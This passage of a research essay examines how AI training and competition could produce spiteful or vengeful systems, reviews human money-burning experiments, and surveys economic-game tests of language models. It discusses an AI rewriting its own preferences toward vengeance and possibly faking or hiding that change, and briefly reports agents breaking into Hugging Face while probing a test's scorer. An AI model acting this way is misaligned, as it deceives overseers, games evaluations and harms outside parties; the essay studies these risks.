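Spite can also spread without affecting what rivals do. Suppose two systems have 10 points each, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. Training that rewards a system's own score discourages this, because the system ends up with fewer points. But if the developer keeps only the system with the higher score, doing so turns a 10–10 tie into a 9–7 win.

Selection by rank also rewards hidden spite. In the output game, a firm with hidden spite earns 15 instead of 16, but its rival earns only 12. The spiteful firm would lose if firms were selected for profit, but win if they were selected for beating their opponents.

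If selection compares a system's score with the average score of the others, harming one rival helps less in a larger population. When a system lowers its own score by 1 to lower one rival's by 3, the others' average falls by 3/(n − 1), where n is the size of the population. The system gains relative to that average only if n is below 4. The effect on the average shrinks quickly as n grows, unless a single act can harm many rivals at once. Schaffer described this effect of finite populations in 1988, and Konrad and Morath's model of war is based on the same arithmetic.

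Selection that keeps only the highest-scoring system can reward spite in a population of any size. Suppose a system has 10 points, the leader has 11, and everyone else has 6. If the system gives up 1 point to lower the leader's score by 3, it wins with 9 points to the leader's 8. This favours attacks on whoever is just ahead, not on everyone.

Developers often train game-playing systems through self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself. In a zero-sum game, spite and self-interest earn the same reward, as in the chess example, so the system could learn either. Macé and colleagues worry that training on many zero-sum games could produce generalised spite, because reducing others' reward reliably leads to success in them. A tournament of mixed-motive games that keeps only the winning systems is more dangerous, since it favours systems that give up points to hurt their competitors.

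### Loyalty to a group and hostility to outsiders

Spite can also develop towards particular groups. Suppose a developer trains two teams and keeps the one with the higher total score. A system improves its team's relative score by 2 if it gives up 1 point to lower an opponent's score by 3 or to raise a teammate's by 3 (own calculation). Selection between teams can therefore favour both loyalty to teammates and hostility to opponents. Konrad and Morath analyse this combination in *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict* (2012).

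However, a system that makes such sacrifices falls behind its own teammates. If the developer then keeps only the best individuals from the winning team, selection within the team works against both loyalty and attacks that also harm the attacker. This does not happen if the team consists of copies of one model, because the developer keeps or discards them all together.

Macé and colleagues suggest that training AI systems in groups could make them spiteful towards other groups if the groups compete for scarce resources or if selection depends on their relative success. Such a system might behave well towards its teammates, so tests that pair it only with teammates would not reveal this spite.

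### Learning spite from people

A system can become spiteful by learning to imitate people, without competing with anyone. If those people often retaliate even when retaliating does them no good, a spiteful objective may predict their behaviour better than a selfish one. The people who rate the system's answers may also reward spiteful behaviour if they favour harsh replies to anyone who has insulted them.

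A system might also learn spite from behaviour that has another cause. Macé and colleagues cite research on the "fixed-pie error", in which negotiators overestimate how far their interests conflict. Suppose a negotiator turns down a deal that would give her side 1 and the other side 6, because she wrongly assumes that anything so good for the other side must hurt hers. A system that believes she understood the deal would wrongly infer that she is spiteful, with σ above 1/6 (own calculation).

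Written material also contains forgiveness and compromise, and a model that can reproduce a vengeful character doesn't necessarily share that character's aims. It is harder to tell whether a model that learns to act spitefully in one setting will do so in others, though fine-tuning experiments can test this directly.

### Threats that training never tests

Some harmful dispositions may survive training because they never affect the score. Suppose two systems repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier table and learn to cooperate because each would punish a defection. They earn 3 points a round whether the punishment would last three rounds or forever. If neither defects, training provides no evidence that one threat is worse than the other.

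The difference appears when something goes wrong after training. If one system defects by mistake with 100 rounds left, three rounds of mutual defection would leave each system 6 points worse off than continued cooperation, while endless punishment would leave each 200 points worse off (own calculation). Macé and colleagues use this as a toy example of how training could fail to remove an overly harsh policy.

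In practice, training often includes some random behaviour, because a system has to try actions to learn how much reward they bring. This gives the system a chance to learn that endless punishment reduces its own reward. The danger is greater for threats to punish acts too rare to occur in training, such as an attempt to seize another system's computers.

A system that carries out punishments in training may learn the wrong reason for them. It could learn to work out which punishment would deter the offender, or it could learn to want offenders to suffer. If both produce similar behaviour in training, the system may learn whichever is simpler, which Macé and colleagues suggest could be an intrinsic desire to punish.

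Human vengefulness may have developed in a similar way, since people sometimes take revenge far beyond what deterrence requires. Macé and colleagues cite religious beliefs in eternal torment for sinners. Few people would have predicted such beliefs just from knowing that a small community benefits from discouraging theft or violence. A developer may likewise be unable to predict an AI system's attitude to punishment from what its training rewarded.

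### An AI system that changes its own preferences

An AI system might choose to become vengeful, just as it might choose to become unforgiving. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested that a system could deter attackers by adding to its utility function "a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this idea.

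The output game shows why a system may need to actually change what it wants, rather than just act as though it had. A selfish firm could announce that it will produce 5.14, hoping that its rival will cut its output to 3.43. But if the rival did so, the selfish firm would earn more by producing only 4.29. The rival can work this out, so it doesn't believe the announcement. A firm that really has a σ of 0.5 would want to produce 5.14, so its rival can believe the announcement (own calculation).

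Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly changes its preferences so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both do this, they get nothing, like two unforgiving sides whose demands clash. If two unchanged agents would split the money evenly, an agent gains by changing as long as fewer than 60 percent of the others have changed (own calculation).

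An AI system would have reason to make such a change to its preferences only if it expected the change to serve its current ones. Miller and colleagues think this usually requires that others can observe the change and that the system cares how they will treat it. A system much more powerful than everyone else would have little to gain. A system that faces several equals would have more reason to change, but they would have reason to suspect that it had faked the change or hidden a mechanism that would later restore its old preferences.

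Miller and colleagues also consider a world in which many AI systems have the same technology, compete for the resources they need to survive, and die if they fall slightly behind. Unless they coordinate, they may each have to give up almost everything they originally valued to influence the others. But this kind of competition seems more likely to produce loyalty to allies and vengefulness towards attackers than spite towards everyone. Other systems will prefer an ally that cares about its friends, and a blackmailer will avoid a victim that wants revenge.

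Generalised spite can make a system easier to manipulate. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI system wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies that want to harm it, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. The spiteful enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips, as the system originally wanted.

### How far this applies to language models

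Most of these arguments assume that AI systems compete with each other during training, which is a poor description of how developers usually train language models. The model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it on answers that people or other models have rated, and on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. Usually, no other agent in the task loses if the model succeeds.

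Selection for relative performance favours spite only when competitors can harm each other. Some training methods reward relative performance. For example, a rater may choose the better of two answers, or the developer may score each answer against the average of several answers to the same question. But an answer can't make the other answers worse, so the model can improve its relative score only by giving better answers.

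Language models could face more of this pressure if developers train them to negotiate, trade or compete in shared environments. Macé and colleagues also mention debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. As with self-play, it is unclear whether a system trained this way would learn to value winning or its opponent's loss. DiGiovanni and colleagues say only that AI systems trained together may come to care about each other's payoffs, to the extent that their training resembles the paper's model.

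Developers don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to know how much of it involves competing agents. Based on what they do publish, spite in current language models seems more likely to come from imitation or faulty generalisation, because neither requires competition. These processes don't always produce spite, since a model can also learn restraint from people and generalise that.

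Competition could have more influence after training, when companies use AI agents to deal with each other. Heifetz and colleagues connect their theory to research on delegation, in which an owner gains by giving a manager a goal other than profit. In the output game, an owner whose rival is selfish does best by handing production to an agent with a σ of 1, and earns 18 instead of 16. If both owners choose their agents' preferences, each picks a σ of 1/3 and earns 13.5 (own calculation). Neither owner needs to feel hostile, but each has to convince the other that its agent has those preferences. A company could easily claim to have a ruthless agent while secretly telling it to maximise profit.

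## How common spite and vengefulness are among people

Language models learn from people's writing and their ratings of answers, so the more spiteful people are, the more spite a model could pick up. People also run the states and companies that are racing to build AI. Economists have tried to measure spite by giving volunteers real money and a chance to destroy someone else's. The share who do ranges from under a tenth to nearly two thirds, depending mostly on the game's design.

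### Paying to destroy a stranger's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) seated 116 people, most of them students, in groups of four with screens between them. Participants first won or lost money by betting. Two players in each group also got extra money, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. These players had about £11 on average, and the others had about £6.

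Everyone then had one anonymous chance to "burn" the others' money, with no way to profit from it. Burning £1 cost between 2 and 25 pence, depending on the session, so wiping out someone's £6 cost between 12 pence and £1.50 (own calculation).

In the main sessions of Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, 62.5 percent of participants burned other people's money, and the average participant lost almost half of their earnings. A price of 25 pence cut the average amount burned by over 40 percent compared with the lower prices, but it had no clear effect on how many people burned, though Zizzo and Oswald had expected it to put most people off.

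Someone who pays 25 pence to destroy £1 of another player's money has a spite coefficient (σ) above 1/4 if the motive is generalised spite. Many of the players who burned money probably had another motive, such as resentment. Players who had received no gift burned gift money much more heavily than money their victims had won by betting, and someone who simply wanted others to lose would treat the two the same. Most burners also took at least as much from the richest player as from the next richest, but this is weaker evidence of resentment, because someone who hated everybody equally and burned everything would also take most from the richest.

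Some players who burned others' money may have expected to be wiped out themselves, which made burning free for them because a player's balance could not end below zero. Zizzo and Oswald found that about a quarter of players went bankrupt, whether or not they had burned, but this doesn't show who had expected to. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo solved the problem by carrying out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player, whose own earnings the others therefore could not burn. Almost half of the participants still burned, and they destroyed about 23 percent of the others' earnings.

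### When people can hide the harm

Abbink and Sadrieh introduced the "joy of destruction" game in *The pleasure of being nasty* (2008). Two players decide at the same time how much of each other's money to destroy. Participants earned the money by rating magazine advertisements, and could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's income in each round. They neither paid nor gained anything by doing so.

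In one version, a random process also destroyed money, so victims couldn't tell whether their partner was to blame. Players chose to destroy money in almost 40 percent of decisions. When everyone could see who had done what, destruction was rare, and victims retaliated at once.

Fear of retaliation could explain that difference, but it can't explain the results of *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), where participants played only once and nobody could retaliate. They had to pay to do harm. About 10 percent did so when they couldn't hide it, according to Watson and colleagues. The rate rose significantly when they could hide it behind a chance that the other player's money would disappear anyway.

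People with a fixed σ who cared only about the outcome should have destroyed less when the loss might happen anyway. Suppose it costs 1 to destroy 6, so that a player does it if σ is above 1/6. If there is a one in three chance that the 6 will vanish anyway, the player's payment destroys only 4 on average, and σ has to be above 1/4 (own calculation). People in fact destroyed more, which suggests that some want to do harm but dislike feeling responsible for it. If so, experiments in which the harm is open will miss some of people's spite.

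Kimbrough and Reiss hid the harm completely in 16 auctions with 48 students in Maastricht. In each auction, bidders made a first bid, saw the highest first bid, and then made a final bid. The winner paid the second-highest final bid, and the losers could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price.

This gave the losers a free way to hurt the winner. If the highest bid is 100 and the other bids are 40 and 30, the winner pays 40. A losing bidder who raises their bid to 99 makes the winner pay 99, without any risk of winning. The winner can't tell this from honest competition.

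Of the 45 students who had the opportunity to do harm, 13 did as much as they could at least half of the time, and 14 did none at least half of the time. Five did the maximum every time, and six never did any. Few chose an amount in between, and the size of the possible loss made no difference. The spite formula predicts this pattern, because when harm is free, anyone with a σ above zero should want as much of it as possible.

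However, bidding 99 is also free for someone who is bored and doesn't care what the winner pays. Spiteful bids became more extreme over the 16 auctions, which could mean that students were learning how to do harm or looking for something to do. Boredom is a less likely explanation where bidding too high can be expensive. In the *Spite vs. risk* auctions, spite explained overbidding better than risk aversion did.

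### Why the rates differ so much

Watson and colleagues found far less spite when people could also choose to be kind. Of their 346 online participants, two thirds paid to raise a partner's score, a quarter left it unchanged, and 8.4 percent paid to lower it.

| Experiment | Cost of destroying 1 | Could players help instead? | How often they did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald | 0.02 to 0.25 | No | 62.5% of people |
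| Zizzo | Varied | No | Almost 50% of people |
| *The pleasure of being nasty*, hidden | 0 | No | Almost 40% of decisions |
| Kimbrough and Reiss | 0 | No | 13 of 45 people did the most harm possible at least half of the time |
| Abbink and Herrmann, open | Above 0 | No | About 10% of people |
| Watson and colleagues | 0.33 | Yes | 8.4% of people |

Price alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom rows. Watson and colleagues charged only slightly more than the highest price set by Zizzo and Oswald, who found that price barely affected how many people burned others' money. The unfair gifts in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment probably matter more, since Watson and colleagues' participants had no such grievance. Those participants may also have been kinder because the instructions called the other player a "partner" and they had just played a game that rewarded trust.

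The experimenters may also have unintentionally encouraged people to burn money. Zizzo and Oswald avoided loaded words, using "eliminate" instead of "burn" in their instructions. But they also encouraged people to practise eliminating money on screen before making a real decision, for at least ten minutes in some sessions. Participants could reasonably have concluded that the experimenters wanted them to eliminate money. We can't tell from the results how many did so for that reason.

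Confusion seems to explain less. In some sessions, Zizzo and Oswald added a spoken explanation stressing that burning money could not make anyone richer. Among participants who appeared to understand the experiment, 58 percent burned money after hearing the explanation, compared with 67 percent without it, but the amount burned was higher with the explanation.

Few people lowered their partner's score in Watson and colleagues' experiment, and many of those who did may have been confused. Of the 29 who lowered it, 16 answered a later question about what they had done, and only nine of those correctly said they had lowered the score. The other seven may have misunderstood the task or been ashamed to admit what they did. If only those nine lowered the score on purpose, the rate of spite was 2.6 percent (own calculation).

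*Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, a meta-analysis, combines 346 results from experiments of this general kind. On average, people destroyed something in 29 percent of decisions, with 34 percent in Europe and 22 percent in the Asia-Pacific region. The rates varied across results, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points even after allowing for chance (own calculation). The regional gap might exist only because researchers in the two regions ran different games. Watson and colleagues add that researchers are less likely to publish an experiment in which nobody misbehaves, so the published rates may be too high.

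The 29 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many people are spiteful. A rate below 10 percent looks more realistic for costly, unprovoked harm to a stranger when helping is just as easy. But only one online experiment directly supports that figure, and its stakes were tiny, with participants earning an average of 65 cents in total.

Small stakes are less of a problem for Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, because at the highest price participants spent about 15 percent of their own earnings on burning other participants' money. Zizzo and Oswald also cite research on the ultimatum game, in which people still reject low offers when the sums are much larger.

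### Sorting people into types

Another approach is to estimate what share of the population has each kind of preference. Zizzo and Oswald found that 62.5 percent of their subjects burned other people's money, and compared this with three such estimates. Offerman and colleagues' 1996 estimate implies that at most 7 percent would do so, Andreoni and Miller's at most 34.5 percent, and Levine's at most 86 percent, so only Levine's is consistent with the result.

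Levine's estimate may not be the most accurate in general. Levine fitted it partly to the ultimatum game, where a greedy proposal may have already annoyed the person responding. Zizzo and Oswald's participants may also have been annoyed, because they had seen others get money without earning it. An estimate based on annoyed people may predict well how other annoyed people behave but exaggerate how much ill will people bear a stranger who has done nothing to them.

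Levine's numbers also don't match how people responded to price. About half of the population in his model are "normal" players, who have a σ of 0.22 towards someone they take to be normal too. They should burn at a price of 10 pence but not at 25 pence, so the share of burners should fall sharply between those prices (own calculation). Zizzo and Oswald found no significant fall. A model with fixed coefficients could match this only if hardly anyone had a σ between 0.02 and 0.25, which seems unlikely. More probably, people first decide whether someone deserves to lose money and only then consider the price.

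Some evidence suggests that some people are consistently more spiteful than others. Kimbrough and Reiss found no significant trend over time in the behaviour of 33 of their 45 students. But each session lasted an hour, which is too short to show that spitefulness is a lasting trait.

Watson and colleagues found that people also respond to what they think others do. They told some participants that earlier players had lowered their partners' scores, and told others that earlier players had raised them. On a scale from −10 (the most harmful choice) to 10 (the most generous), the first group's choices were 1.25 points lower than the second group's. Most of the first group were still generous, and there was little sign that hearing about spite led people to harm their partners.

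### Retaliation and hostility to outsiders

People do much more harm when they have something to avenge. In the meta-analysis, destruction was most common in vendetta games, in which one act of aggression can set off a feud. Players in these games destroyed something in about 60 percent of decisions, twice the overall average. Some of them may have been trying to deter the next attack. This may also explain some of the retaliation that Abbink and Sadrieh saw, since their participants played repeatedly.

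McCullough and colleagues report that the desire for revenge is a cause of 10 to 20 percent of homicides worldwide, and that in the studies they cite it played a part in 61 percent of school shootings and 27 percent of bombings. Revenge is therefore a common motive for serious violence, but this doesn't mean that vengeful people are usually violent, since almost everyone has wanted revenge at some time and very few people kill.

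Some people also punish those who have behaved well. Suppose four players each have 20 units of money and can put some or all of it into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the contributors end up with 24 each and the free rider with 44 (own calculation). Players can then pay to reduce each other's earnings. Contributors often punish the free rider, but sometimes the free rider punishes the contributors, which researchers call antisocial punishment.

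Envy can't explain this, because the free rider is already ahead. Spite can, and so can revenge for being punished in an earlier round.

Antisocial punishment is more common in some societies than in others. As evidence, Watson and colleagues cite *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) and a study by Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020). Watson and colleagues expect spite to vary in the same way. A rate measured among British or Dutch students may therefore not hold elsewhere.

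Experiments with anonymous strangers also leave out hostility between groups. Macé and colleagues describe a willingness to do great harm to outsiders as more widespread than generalised spite, and think it played a large role in historical genocides and war crimes. They cite a hypothesis that it evolved when groups of men competed for mates.

Someone with a σ close to zero towards strangers but a very high σ towards a hated group would appear harmless in the money-burning experiments. Atrocities are also an unreliable guide to how common such hatred is, because people have taken part in them out of fear, obedience or greed, and a few people who hate a group can organise many who don't.

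### What people say about themselves

Psychologists also measure spite with questionnaires, which ask people whether they would accept harm to themselves to hurt someone else. People who score high on spitefulness tend to score high on other "dark" traits, such as sadism, psychopathy and narcissism. Some psychologists therefore think a general factor, which they call D, underlies all of these traits.

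In one set of responses from more than 37,000 people, over 16 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. If they meant equal suffering, this implies a σ of at least 1 towards those people. If two sides felt this way about each other, there would be no settlement that both preferred to fighting.

But the share of people who would act like this is almost certainly lower than 16 percent. Agreeing with a statement has no consequences, and people who choose to take a test of their dark traits may not be typical. The statement also refers to "some people", so a respondent might have been thinking of a man who had abused her. Her answer would then be evidence of vengefulness, but not of how she treats strangers.

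Questionnaires can also underestimate these traits, because people with strong dark traits often conceal them and some don't recognise them in themselves. Answers do have some connection with behaviour. In Martínez and Maner's studies, people who scored higher on spite were more willing to pay to punish selfishness. But we can't infer from that correlation what share of people would start a fight that would harm them too.

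### Does revenge aim at deterrence?

McCullough and colleagues argue that revenge evolved because it deters future offences. If people took revenge only to deter, vengefulness would cause few conflicts that self-interest didn't already cause. The paper describes a person's attitude to someone else with a "welfare tradeoff ratio", the weight the person gives to the other's welfare compared with their own. With a ratio of 1/2, a person will take a benefit of 1 for themselves even if the other loses up to 2. With a ratio of 0, they ignore the other's losses, and with a negative ratio, they will give up some of their own welfare to cause them. A spite coefficient is this ratio with its sign reversed.

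A thief who gains $10 by doing $100 of damage shows that his ratio towards the victim, meaning the weight he gives the victim's welfare relative to his own, is below 1/10. McCullough and colleagues distinguish an intrinsic ratio from a monitored one, which reflects what might happen if the other person found out and responded. In their account, revenge raises the thief's monitored ratio by making him expect retaliation if he steals again. He then acts as though he valued the victim's welfare more, even though he still doesn't care about the victim.

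The loss needed to deter the thief depends on how likely the victim is to identify him. Just over $20 is enough if the victim identifies him half of the time, but the loss has to be more than $200 if the victim identifies him only 5 percent of the time. An avenger who matches the damage will impose a loss of $100 in both cases, which is five times what deterrence requires in the first and half of what it requires in the second (own calculation).

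According to a review of revenge by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), which Macé and colleagues cite, people seem to behave more like this avenger than like someone calculating how to deter others. Macé and colleagues conclude that, if these findings are robust, vengefulness either evolved for some reason besides deterrence or now operates in situations where it no longer deters anyone.

This doesn't refute McCullough and colleagues. Hunger evolved because people need food, but hungry people rarely think about nutrition, and a desire for revenge could likewise deter offenders without the avenger thinking about deterrence. This defence could be used to explain away any result, but McCullough and colleagues accept that their theory would be in doubt if revenge lacked the features expected of a system for deterrence. For example, people should mind deliberate harm more than accidental harm,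 and the evidence on forgiveness in repeated games supports this.

In bargaining, what an avenger wants now matters more than why the desire for revenge evolved. Someone who wants only deterrence can stop once the offender is no longer a threat, but someone who wants the punishment to fit the crime may still demand it even after the offender has disarmed and future safety is guaranteed.

### From individuals to wars and leaders

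It is harder to show that individual vengefulness leads to war. McCullough and colleagues limit their theory to conflicts between individuals and take no position on whether the same psychology evolved to govern conflicts between groups. The Colombian polls and the survey experiments by Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang suggest that anger at an enemy can affect what the public will support, but neither is strong evidence that vengefulness is the reason.

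Even a very accurate survey of the public would be weak evidence about the few people who lead states and AI companies. Suppose 8.4 percent of people are willing to pay to harm a stranger, and leaders are a random sample of the population. The chance that at least one leader has this trait is then 16 percent among two rivals and 41 percent among six. If the rate is instead 2.6 percent, these chances fall to 5 and 15 percent (own calculation).

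Leaders are not a random sample of people, and it isn't clear whether they are more or less spiteful than average. Ruthless people may want power more and may be more willing to do what it takes to get it. But a person who pays to hurt others also makes enemies and wastes money, and colleagues or voters may get rid of them before they reach the top. The experiments provide no evidence on this, because none of the subjects were heads of government or chief executives.

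A leader's situation also differs from that of a laboratory participant, and the differences could matter as much as character. Leaders know who their rivals are, have often dealt with them for years, and may have real wrongs to avenge, so vengefulness should be a greater danger than the low rates of unprovoked harm suggest. But advisers, boards and legislatures can restrain a leader who wants to start a pointless fight, and an open attack invites retaliation. These restraints are weakest when a leader can act in secret and blame an accident, as participants could in the hidden version of the joy-of-destruction game.

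## What tests of language models show

Researchers have tested language models on many of the games that economists use to study people, but they have hardly ever tested whether a model will pay to make a stranger worse off, which is the choice that best reveals spite. Most tests measure cooperation, retaliation or punishment, and in these a selfish or fair-minded player could often make the same choices as a spiteful one. The results also depend on whether the researchers tested a model's default behavior, told it to play a character, or trained it to behave in a certain way. This matters because a model that is hostile only when asked to be poses a different danger from one that is hostile by default.

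### Harm that gains nothing

A search of recent preprints found no experiment that let a language model pay to destroy a stranger's money. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes a money-burning game with human players, who could spend up to 40 pence to cut the bonuses of others who had looked up a model's answers.

The closest test of recent models is probably the "harmony game" that *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used to check whether models understood the game. In a harmony game, a player gets a higher payoff by cooperating, whatever the other player does. For example, two cooperators might get 4 each, two defectors 1 each, and a lone defector 3 while the cooperator gets 2. Defecting then always lowers the defector's payoff by 1 and the other player's by 2, so only a player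 with a spite coefficient (σ) above 1/2 should defect (own calculation).

Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which date from late 2025 and early 2026, cooperated almost uniformly. This is some evidence against strong, unprovoked spite, though mild spite would not show up in such a game. The older Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did less well. De Melo and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand the game, which seems more likely than spite.

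*The Pain Axis*, a 2026 paper, includes choices in which a model loses nothing by causing harm. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from 2024, never chose to delete a user's photos or another model's weights (the numbers that make up a model) when it could do nothing instead. Even slight spite towards users or other models should have led to some deletions, but neither had competed with Qwen or wronged it, so these choices don't test for spite towards rivals or for unforgivingness.

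The researchers then steered the model by adding patterns to its internal activity. A pattern associated with pain led it to delete the photos 75 percent of the time and the other model's weights 58 percent of the time, compared with 13 and 21 percent for a random pattern. But the pain pattern also led it to delete its own weights 75 percent of the time. The pattern seems to have made the model destructive in general, which someone who saw only the photo results could mistake for spite.

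AI agents can also do serious harm for practical reasons. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### What a defection reveals

Researchers test models most often on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a poor test of spite because even a mildly benevolent player might defect. With the payoffs in the earlier table, cooperating in a single round makes sense against a cooperator only if σ is below −2/3, and against a defector only if σ is below −1/4 (own calculation).

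*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 percent. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play a single round.

Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. A result for one model therefore does not reliably predict how the next model from the same company will behave.

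Self-interest can explain the behavior of the least cooperative models. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected from the first round, and its stated reason was that defecting was the dominant strategy. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, when its partner could no longer respond. A selfish player who values a reputation only for its benefits would do the same, like the state in the earlier example that gives up its last island once it has no more rivals to deter.

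Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, compared with a typical 10 to 20 percent for people. It may put some value on its partner's payoff, or it may not take into account that the last round is different. Affonso's design can't rule out either explanation. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that three earlier language models also cooperated more than people overall when their opponents varied in hostility.

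### Punishment without much spite

If a change to a model made it more spiteful, we would expect it to cooperate less and punish more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer immediately with models that reason first, over 100 plays of each game. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The last column of the table gives the average minimum share that a model would accept in the ultimatum game.

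| Model | Cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemma | Punishes as victim | Punishes as onlooker | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 13% | 98% | 10% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 4% | 59% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 74% | 81% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 79% | 100% | 22% |

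OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models cooperated less and punished less, which suggests selfishness. DeepSeek's results were mixed, because R1 punished less as a victim but turned down larger offers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell only from 100 to 96 percent when it reasoned first.

The last column also sets an upper limit on how spiteful the models could be towards everyone. A player who accepts 10 percent of the money, leaving the other with 90 percent, has a σ of at most 0.11. For R1's average of 22 percent, the limit is 0.28 (own calculation). In Levine's data, by comparison, people rejected offers of 30 percent about a third of the time.

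GPT-4o punished far more often as an onlooker than as a victim. A model that held personal grudges would more likely do the reverse. GPT-4o may have learned from human writing and ratings that people approve more of defending others than of getting even.

Onlookers' punishments can still be vengeful, since the definition covers harm to anyone who has broken a norm. *Outraged AI* (2025) is stronger evidence of this because it varied the price of punishing. An onlooker with 10 points could wipe out the earnings of someone who had divided 30 points, at a price ranging from 0 to 9 points. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 punished unfair divisions more often than people did and gave less weight to the price. If the offender kept 27 points and punishing cost 9, a punisher who valued only the offender's loss would need a σ above 1/3 towards that offender (own calculation).

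This calculation assumes that the model prefers more points to fewer. People in such experiments usually exchange their points for money, but a model may have no use for them. It might then punish regardless of how many points it loses, because punishing seems the right thing to do in the story, and its choices would not reveal a σ.

The other available options also matter, as they did when Watson and colleagues let people help a partner as well as harm one. In the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players could reward or punish each other. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while no model punished more than 0.88 times per reward. Llama-3.3-70B contributed slightly more to the common pool than people did and used mostly rewards. A model that punishes readily when its only other option is to do nothing may therefore prefer to reward when it can.

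Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had versions of the 2024 model Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, play a similar game in groups of four. Some versions punished the players who had contributed most. Revenge can't explain this, because it began in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. Spite could explain it, but the pattern changed when Teo reworded the instructions. Lasting spite should not depend so much on wording, and small models may just misread the rules.

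### Do models hold grudges?

Early chatbots looked unforgiving in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in 2022 and 2023, cooperated until their partner betrayed them, then refused to cooperate again however often the partner cooperated afterwards. *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (Roberts, Moore and Fisher, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the study.

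This looks like grim trigger, but the models may simply have expected another betrayal, as some people who use that strategy do. Language models also learn to continue text plausibly, and after a few rounds of defection, the most plausible continuation may be more defection.

The idea that models find it hard to restore trust has persisted since those chatbots were tested. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites Akata and colleagues, among others, for this idea and notes that people have the same difficulty. Affonso describes Google's Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, but measures forgiveness by how often a model cooperates just after its partner has defected. An unforgiving player that never makes peace would score zero on this measure, but so would a player using tit-for-tat, which makes peace as soon as its partner cooperates.

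To tell them apart, an experimenter has to see how the model responds after its partner returns to cooperating. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) does this with two producers, whose joint profit is highest if each makes 3.75 units. When the experimenters raised one producer's output to 5.625, the language-model agent running the other produced 5. In the next round they cut the first producer's output to 2.5, and the agent cut its own to 3.75.

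The paper interprets the 5 units as punishment, but 5 is also what each of two selfish producers would make in equilibrium with these payoffs (own calculation), so the agent may just have stopped cooperating for a round. It cooperated again as soon as its rival cut production, which an unforgiving agent would not have done. However, this was a single planted betrayal, and the rival's cut was large enough to amount to an apology.

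A vengeful player also has to believe that someone has wronged it or broken a norm, and recent models seem to see less malice than people do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models and people why a doctor might have reported a colleague's fraud. Four models current in autumn 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) rated the motive of harming the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did on a six-point scale.

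Wu and Shi also had Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, complete a sentence about an employee's motives in a similar story. It mentioned a wish to harm or get back at colleagues in at most 1 percent of its answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent for people. But that share rose to between 55 and 93 percent when the story gave the employee a grudge, which shows that the model has a concept of revenge and uses it when the story supplies a motive.

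In Levine's theory, a player's ill will depends on what they think the other player is like, so a charitable view of others may make a model slower to retaliate, but also easier to exploit. However, Wu and Shi tested how models explain a third person's behaviour, and a model might judge its own opponent differently.

### Models told to be hostile

*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open models, including Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS 20B, in one-off ultimatum games over €40. Before playing, each model was told how much of the "dark" factor D it had, on a five-level scale from fair and cooperative to ruthless. As proposer, a model could either split the money evenly or keep €32 and offer €8.

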